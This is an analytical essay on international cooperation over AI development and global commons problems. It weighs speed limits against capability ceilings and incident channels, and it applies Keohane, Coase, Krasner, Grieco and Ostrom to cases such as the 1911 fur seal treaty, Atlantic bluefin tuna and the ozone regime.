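The Associated Press reported that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks it would help China catch up. Whether a slowdown would do so depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's best system scores 100, the rival's scores 60, and each gains 20 points a year, so the leader is two years ahead. If both accept a ceiling of 120, the leader reaches it after one year and the rival after three, which eliminates the lead. If they instead agree to halve their pace, each gains 10 points a year, and the 40-point gap becomes a four-year lead.

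A leader should therefore prefer a limit on speed and a follower should prefer a ceiling, even if both think that slowing down is wise. This gives them something to bargain over. The calculation assumes that both countries comply, so it depends on verification. A limit on speed is harder to verify than a ceiling, because inspectors have to know where each country started and how far it has moved since.

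Exchanging plans and test methods raises a similar difficulty, because some of the information is risky to reveal. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would handle models that became too dangerous. A company can say what it would do at a given level of danger without revealing how close it is to that level, which avoids the risk of frightening a rival into racing. The leading American developers also share some information on threats and weaknesses through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Regulators could share test methods in the same way, and Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive (EconoTimes). Some tests are dangerous to share, though, because a good method for finding out whether a model can help to make a pathogen is partly a guide to getting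 that help.

### One strong body or many weak ones

In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts and colleagues argue against putting much hope in an ambitious new institution, because the leading powers are competing over AI, existing international bodies are often deadlocked, and governments disagree about what matters most. They would rather strengthen the existing loose network, in which the UN, the OECD group of mostly rich countries, standards bodies and the national institutes each do part of the work. If one of them stalls, the others can continue, and members can adapt more easily when the technology changes.

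But a network leaves gaps, and countries can choose whichever forum suits them. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI but is also willing to talk to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The US government prefers bilateral talks and has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI at all (Stan). Because the two powers prefer different forums, a network can be active without the two ever agreeing on a rule.

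Whether one institution or several would work better probably depends on the task. Safety tests improve when several institutes try different methods and find one another's mistakes. A register of chips is useful only if it is nearly complete, because developers can use any chips missing from it. It is therefore reasonable to want many testers and a single register. Roberts and colleagues' objections apply mainly to the register.

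The US government shares the objection about sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan). Every serious form of verification would require countries to give up some sovereignty, since foreigners would inspect their most valuable laboratories. Defenders can answer that states accept such visits under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties when they want to inspect others. Countries would give up less sovereignty under the certification of jurisdictions, because each government would write and enforce its own rules. The incident channel requires them to give up almost none, which helps explain why the two governments agreed to build it first.

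Smaller companies complain instead that safety rules protect the firms already in the lead. A $20 million audit would cost a company earning $20 billion 0.1 percent of its revenue, but would cost one earning $40 million half its revenue. Rules that apply only to very large training runs avoid most of this problem as long as small companies cannot build dangerous models. If the computation needed to build such models keeps falling, regulators will eventually have to choose between exempting small developers and covering all the dangerous systems. Regulators could pay for the audits with public money, but large developers would still have more influence over what the auditors look for, because they employ most of the people who understand the newest models.

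People also disagree about when to act. Countries quickly agreed on nuclear warnings after Chernobyl, and some conclude from this that a crisis creates the will to agree, so the sensible preparation is to have drafts ready. For AI, that would mean preparing a definition of an incident, a list of contacts and tested monitoring equipment. Others reply that the first AI crisis may be too large to learn from, or that governments may blame each other for it and stop talking.

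These two positions differ less about what to do in 2027 than they seem to. Monitoring equipment takes years to develop and test, so a government that wants to use it after a crisis has to start paying for it well before one. They disagree more about binding limits. Waiting for a crisis would give governments better evidence of what to limit, but it would also give developers more time to build systems that are harder to control, and the leading country more time to decide that it no longer needs an agreement.

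## Does failed bargaining show that an institution is needed?

Proposals for an international AI body usually begin with a failed bargain. Companies race, governments do not coordinate, and so somebody should build an institution. That conclusion takes four steps:

1. Bargaining fails because liability is unsettled, information is poor or bargaining is costly.
2. An institution could repair the condition that fails.
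3. It would do so more cheaply than separate agreements or any other remedy.
4. States would create the institution and keep it.

Keohane's inversion of the Coase theorem supports only a small part of the claim that failed bargaining shows an institution is needed. It implies that at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail for a regime to have value, but such a failure doesn't guarantee that a particular regime will have value.

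Two countries may fail to agree because they have nothing worth agreeing on, as when a filter costing 30 would prevent a harm of only 20. Bargaining can also fail when all of Coase's conditions hold. In Dixit and Olson's model, countries have full information and can negotiate for free, but some still do better by staying out of the negotiations. Climate negotiators have had a secretariat and almost yearly conferences since the mid-1990s, but neither gives a country that prefers to free ride much reason to contribute.

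### When a framework pays for itself

Keohane's cost test applies to the third step. If each separate agreement costs 10, each agreement inside a regime costs 4, and setting up the regime costs 30, the regime has the lower total cost once there are six or more agreements.

That calculation treats each agreement as independent, but Keohane's idea of issue density is mainly about agreements that affect one another. A government may be able to cut its industrial tariffs safely only if others cut their farm tariffs. Its warships' passage through a strait may depend on a wider decision about territorial waters. Suppose that every pair of separate agreements costs another 3 to reconcile, and that common rules inside a regime remove this cost. With n agreements there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the regime pays when

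10n + 3n(n − 1)/2 > 30 + 4n.

Three agreements cost 39 if made separately and 42 inside the regime. Four cost 58 separately and 46 inside, so the regime now costs less once there are four or more agreements. Ten cost 235 separately and 70 inside.

Density can also make a regime harder to build. Keohane concedes this in a footnote, citing the 1970s talks on the law of the sea, where many issues were linked. If the founders have to reconcile every pair of issues before the regime can open, at 3 a pair, the advantage disappears and the regime is again worthwhile only from the sixth agreement. At 5 a pair, it is never worthwhile. A long list of connected problems therefore does not by itself justify one large institution. It also matters whether governments can settle the connections more easily all at once or as they arise.

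### Coase's objection: every remedy has costs

Trachtman (1997), in *The Theory of the Firm and the Theory of the International Economic Organization*, took Coase's warning that every remedy has costs and applied it to bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Trachtman's hypothesis is that states design institutions to maximise

NG = TG − (TL + TC),

where NG is the net gain, TG is what governments gain from their dealings with one another, TL is what they lose from them, and TC is the cost of reaching agreements and running institutions. On this view, general calls for "strong" institutions are as mistaken as a general refusal to have any. Trachtman admits that the equation may be too hard to use in full except in fairly limited cases.

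Political remedies have costs that their supporters often leave out. *Coasean Bargaining to Address Environmental Externalities* (Libecap, 2016) counts lobbying among them, and notes that officials don't bear the losses their mistakes cause. Such costs arise even in a country with a working legislature and courts, as the American market in sulphur dioxide permits shows. A 1990 law capped power companies' emissions and let them trade permits, and by one estimate ordinary regulation would have cost more than three times as much for the same cut. But the law also let officials cancel or change permits without compensation, and from 2005 they treated some states more strictly because of harm downwind. After court challenges the market collapsed, leaving companies with some 12 million saved permits they could no longer use and losses of about $3 billion.

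Keohane can accept Coase's point, because he wrote that a good economist would weigh the cost of a new institution against the cost of the failure it was meant to correct. Coase's point is a stronger objection to a common argument for institutions, which compares the present arrangement, with all its failures, to a new body that works exactly as its designers intend.

### Agreeing to build it

Creating an institution is itself a bargain among the same governments, which still have secrets and still want others to pay. American oil companies faced a similar problem when they tried to run shared underground fields as single units. Libecap (2013), in *Addressing Global Environmental Externalities*, reports that companies on seven fields in Texas and New Mexico took between four and nine years to agree on how to do this. One agreement took six years and at least 58 rounds of voting. At Prudhoe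 Bay in Alaska, companies took 32 years to consolidate the main leases. Agreement took this long even though the companies had engineers, a great deal of money at stake and courts to enforce their contracts.

Keohane recognised this problem. Some government has to gain enough for itself to organise the regime. Suppose a regime costs 30 to set up and saves its members 60 in total. A government that would pay the whole cost and receive a quarter of the savings would lose 15, so it won't set up the regime, even though the group would gain 30. A government that would receive more than half the savings might, because it would gain more than it paid. The United States was in roughly that position after the Second World War, when it led the creation of the trade and monetary regimes. A crisis can also push governments to act, as when oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency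 after the 1973 oil shock.

Keohane's main reply is that regimes are easier to keep than to create. Suppose that a regime costs 30 to found and 5 a year to maintain, that it brings a benefit of 9 a year, and that governments look ten years ahead. The regime is worth founding because the benefit of 90 exceeds the total cost of 80. If the benefit then falls to 6 a year, nobody would found the regime, but its members will keep it because 6 is still more than the yearly upkeep of 5. Keohane also argued that if regimes cost nothing to build, agreements would cost nothing either, and nobody would need regimes.

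This explains why old institutions survive, but it doesn't help much in a field that has none. A surviving institution may also have stopped doing its main job. The World Trade Organization was easy to keep, but its appeals body needs American consent to replace each judge whose term ends. The United States blocked new appointments, so the body has been unable to function since 2019, according to Morse (2025), in *Information Fragmentation and Global Governance in Hard Times*. Countries brought 92 disputes to the organisation between 2015 and 2019, but only 28 between 2020 and 2023.

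### Krasner: which good deal?

Keohane's theory is about countries that miss a deal that would benefit them all. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that countries often face a different problem. They can see several good deals but disagree about which to choose. For example, almost any division of radio frequencies is better than letting stations drown each other out, but each country wants the best frequencies for itself.

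Suppose one frequency plan gives country A a benefit of 60 and country B 30, another gives A 30 and B 60, and each gets 10 without a plan. Both plans are efficient. Better information will not settle which one they choose, because neither side has misunderstood anything, but power can. If A's transmitters are strong enough to get it 35 without a plan, A will refuse the plan that gives it 30, and B must accept the other plan or have none. Krasner found that where states disagreed on principles and power was very uneven, as with broadcasts into other countries and satellite photography, no regime formed and the strong states did as they pleased.

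Keohane had partly allowed for this. In the 1982 article he wrote that powerful states' preferences would count for more, and that a voluntary choice need not be an equal one. A regime can also help by supplying a rule for dividing gains, so governments don't have to fight over every deal. The Rhine countries used the same percentages for decades, but they had to agree on them first. James Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that when a rule is expected to last, each side has more reason to hold out for better terms. So when governments are fighting over shares, a permanent institution may make the first agreement harder to reach.

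### Grieco: who gains more?

Joseph Grieco, another political scientist, argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state may reject a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits a rival more. Today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. Grieco wrote a state's satisfaction as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it minds the gap. Keohane's states have a k of zero.

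In the filter example, both countries gain at any price between A's cost of 30 and B's loss of 100. At a price of 90, A gains 60 and B gains 10. If k is 0.5, B subtracts half the gap of 50 from its gain, which leaves a satisfaction of −15, so B refuses. Applying the same calculation to both sides narrows the acceptable prices to between 47.5 and 82.5. At a price of 65, each country gains 35, so both accept however large k is. Concern about relative gains makes bargaining harder, but it makes a deal impossible only when the parties can't divide the gain evenly enough. That is most likely when the gain is military, because a country may not think any sum of money makes up for becoming weaker than its rival.

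Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the relative gains problem shrinks quickly as more countries take part, because a country that refuses every uneven deal will fall behind the others that accept them. Grieco's argument is strongest for two rivals with no close third, which is roughly the position of the United States and China in AI.

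### Treaties that everyone keeps

Defenders of international institutions often point out that states mostly keep their promises, as Keohane does by quoting the lawyer Louis Henkin. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply because most treaties require little. If a country would have cut its emissions by 28 percent anyway and promises to cut them by 30, it will probably comply, but the treaty has added at most two percentage points to the cut. A treaty that required much more would give members a stronger reason to cheat, so it would need stronger penalties.

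This fits Barrett's theory that a treaty can attract many members only when they have little to gain from it. It also fits the 1985 sulphur protocol, which required a 30 percent cut that some members found easy. But a good compliance record proves neither that a treaty is weak nor that it works. To tell the difference, researchers have to estimate what the members would have done without the treaty.

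Researchers have tested whether promising to follow an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for ordinary trade changes what governments do. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of this difference arose because the governments that signed already meant to keep payments free. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found an effect. The promise probably changed some governments' behavior, but by less than the first comparison suggested.

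The ozone treaty fits Downs and his colleagues' argument best, because it required deep cuts and had a trade ban to enforce them. So they object mainly to institutions that monitor and advise but can't penalize countries for cheating or leaving.

### Four countries divide the seals

Countries can sometimes solve a problem with a single treaty and no permanent body. The North Pacific fur seal breeds on a few islands that belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan, but it feeds in the open sea. In the late nineteenth century Canadian crews, and later Japanese ones, began to hunt the seals there. They killed many nursing females, whose pups then starved, and lost many of the seals they shot.

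The United States first claimed a right to protect its seals at sea, but an arbitration tribunal in Paris rejected the claim in 1893. In 1897 Congress banned Americans from hunting seals at sea, which left more seals for hunters from other countries. That year the United States, Russia and Japan signed a *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*, but it could take effect only if Britain joined on Canada's behalf, and Britain refused.

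The Paris ruling had at least made clear that other countries' ships had the right to hunt at sea, so the owners of the islands had to pay them to stop, as Coase would have predicted. In July 1911 the four governments agreed to the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, which banned hunting at sea across the North Pacific. In return, the United States and Russia each gave 15 percent of the skins taken on their islands to Canada and another 15 percent to Japan. Japan gave each of the others 10 percent of its own, smaller catch. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each as an advance against later deliveries of skins.

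Some invented figures show why the deal could hold without an enforcer. If nobody hunts at sea, the seals are worth 100 a year to an island's owner. If two other countries hunt at sea, the owner gets only 40 and they get 10 each, because hunting there is costly and wasteful. Under the treaty, the owner gives each of them skins worth 15 and keeps 70, so all three gain. A country that goes back to hunting might earn 12 because it has less competition, but it loses its 15. If the owner stops handing over skins, the others go back to hunting and the owner gets only 40 again.

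Outsiders could still have spoiled the deal by starting to hunt. The four countries discouraged this by refusing skins taken at sea and, according to *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911), by closing their ports to ships that hunted seals there. The herd grew to well over a million before Japan left the treaty in 1941, complaining that the seals ate too many fish.

The treaty had no secretariat and didn't need one. It had only four members and dealt mainly with one animal, although it also restricted the killing of sea otters. Officials could count the seals and the skins on the islands. In 1957 the same countries, with Canada now signing for itself, replaced it with the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, which set up a commission. By then they wanted joint research on the herd and on how much fish it ate, and this research raised new questions every year.

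### Clubs, acting alone and Ostrom's many centres

A group of willing countries can sometimes solve a problem that a global body can't. Tuna swim through the waters of many Pacific island states, and eight of these states have managed tuna fishing together under the Nauru Agreement of 1982. Libecap describes how they limit the total number of days vessels may fish and let licensed vessels trade those days. They succeed partly because their waters cover so much of the tuna's range that foreign fleets can't easily go elsewhere.

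Small, informal bodies may also keep working when larger ones are deadlocked. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council required every country to outlaw the financing of terrorism but said little about what the laws should contain. Morse notes that the Financial Action Task Force, whose standards are not legally binding, worked out the details. Morse also sees drawbacks, since such bodies exclude many of the countries their rules affect and do much of their work where legislatures don't see it. A club also needs something that outsiders want. The island states have fish, banks can refuse foreign customers, and a climate club could limit access to its markets.

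Countries can also act alone. This works well when the benefit at home covers the cost, as it did when the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans, but it works badly when others take what the country holding back leaves, as happened with the seals after 1897.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, thought people put too much faith in a single authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described villages and fishing communities that had looked after shared pastures, irrigation channels and fishing grounds for generations without government control or private ownership. The successful groups knew who was entitled to use the resource, and members contributed in proportion to the benefits they received. They chose monitors who answered to the users, and had cheap ways to settle disputes. Higher authorities let them make their own rules.

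Ostrom later argued that cities, regions, companies and countries should cut emissions through many overlapping decision-making bodies, without waiting for a global treaty. A cut often has local benefits that a simple model leaves out. In the climate example, a cut costs a country 10 and prevents only 3 of climate damage there. If burning less coal also gives its people cleaner air worth 8, the country gains 1 by acting alone. Ostrom acknowledged that some would still free ride and that dirty industries could move elsewhere. Her approach is therefore most useful for cuts whose local benefits nearly cover their cost.

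Local rules also matter when a global scheme exists. The UN's forest programme, launched in 2008, lets emitters in rich countries pay to protect tropical forests. Libecap cites Lee Alston and Krister Andersson, who found that outside regulation can make villagers less sure of their rights to a forest and so less willing to protect it. A new institution can thus weaken one that already works, possibly without its designers noticing.

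### Libecap on why some problems get solved

Libecap compares several global problems to explain why governments have dealt with some and not others. He argues that agreement is less likely when the science is uncertain, when countries value the result differently, when some know things that others don't, and when cheating or joining late is easy. The table lists his cases and their status when he wrote in 2013.

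| Problem | What made agreement easy or hard | Result by 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Unique habitats | Known value, few people to compensate, fixed borders | Nearly 7,000 national parks |
| Trade in endangered species | Customs officers can check goods, but exporters want compensation | 178 member countries, disputes over ivory |
| Ozone layer | Few producers, clear harm, payments to poorer countries | CFC production almost ended |
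| Atlantic bluefin tuna | Stocks hard to count, new fleets free to enter | Stocks low, quotas still too high in Libecap's view |
| Greenhouse gases | Costs almost everywhere, uncertain and widely spread benefits | Emissions still rising |

The parks show that an agreement can be easy to reach but unfair. Colonial authorities founded Nairobi National Park in 1946 and displaced the Maasai who lived there. Libecap observes that in some cases the inhabitants had no political voice, so their losses played little part in the negotiations. The governments reduced transaction costs by leaving out people who had something to lose, as the Rhine governments did in Alsace.

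The tuna case looks better now than when Libecap wrote. The commission that manages Atlantic tuna grew from 9 members in 1970 to 48 in 2008, and each newcomer wanted a share of the catch. The eastern stock of breeding fish fell from about 315,000 tonnes in 1958 to about 180,000 in 2009. In late 2009, while governments were discussing a ban on international trade in the fish, the commission cut the eastern quota sharply. Governments rejected the ban by 68 votes to 20 in 2010, but the commission kept the quota low and tightened its checks on catches, and the eastern stock recovered. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern", although the western stock was still badly depleted.

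The recovery is evidence against treating Libecap's list as a forecast. The tuna still crossed the same ocean and many of the same countries still wanted them, but better catch records made cheating harder, and the threat of a trade ban probably made members more willing to accept cuts. Transaction costs therefore depend partly on the institutions countries already have. This supports Keohane, since the commission had failed for decades but members could still use it when they finally wanted lower quotas.

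### When "necessary" is the right word

An institution is necessary for a goal if no workable arrangement without it would reach that goal. It is useful but not necessary if countries could reach the goal without it but would need more time, money or effort. Showing that an institution is necessary therefore requires naming the goal and ruling out the alternatives.

The claim that an institution is needed is strongest when countries would gain from cooperating but must keep revising their arrangements, so a single treaty would soon be out of date. To go from halving their use of CFCs to ending it, the ozone treaty's members had to tighten the limits repeatedly, judge requests for exemptions and pay for new factories in poorer countries. They probably could not have done all that without a permanent procedure. The claim is also strong when a system, such as a register of AI chips, works only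 if it is nearly complete.

An institution is better described as useful than as needed when a few countries can settle one matter and see whether everyone is complying, as they could with the seals. The Rhine commission was also useful rather than needed, since it gave governments shared measurements but could not make them act on those measurements. The Trail dispute is an intermediate case. The governments probably needed an outside tribunal to decide who owed what, but they could dissolve it once it had ruled.

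Countries may not build an institution even when it is necessary. If Barrett is right, deep cuts in greenhouse gases require penalties for countries that stay out of a treaty. Governments have met about the climate almost every year since 1995 but have never agreed on such penalties.
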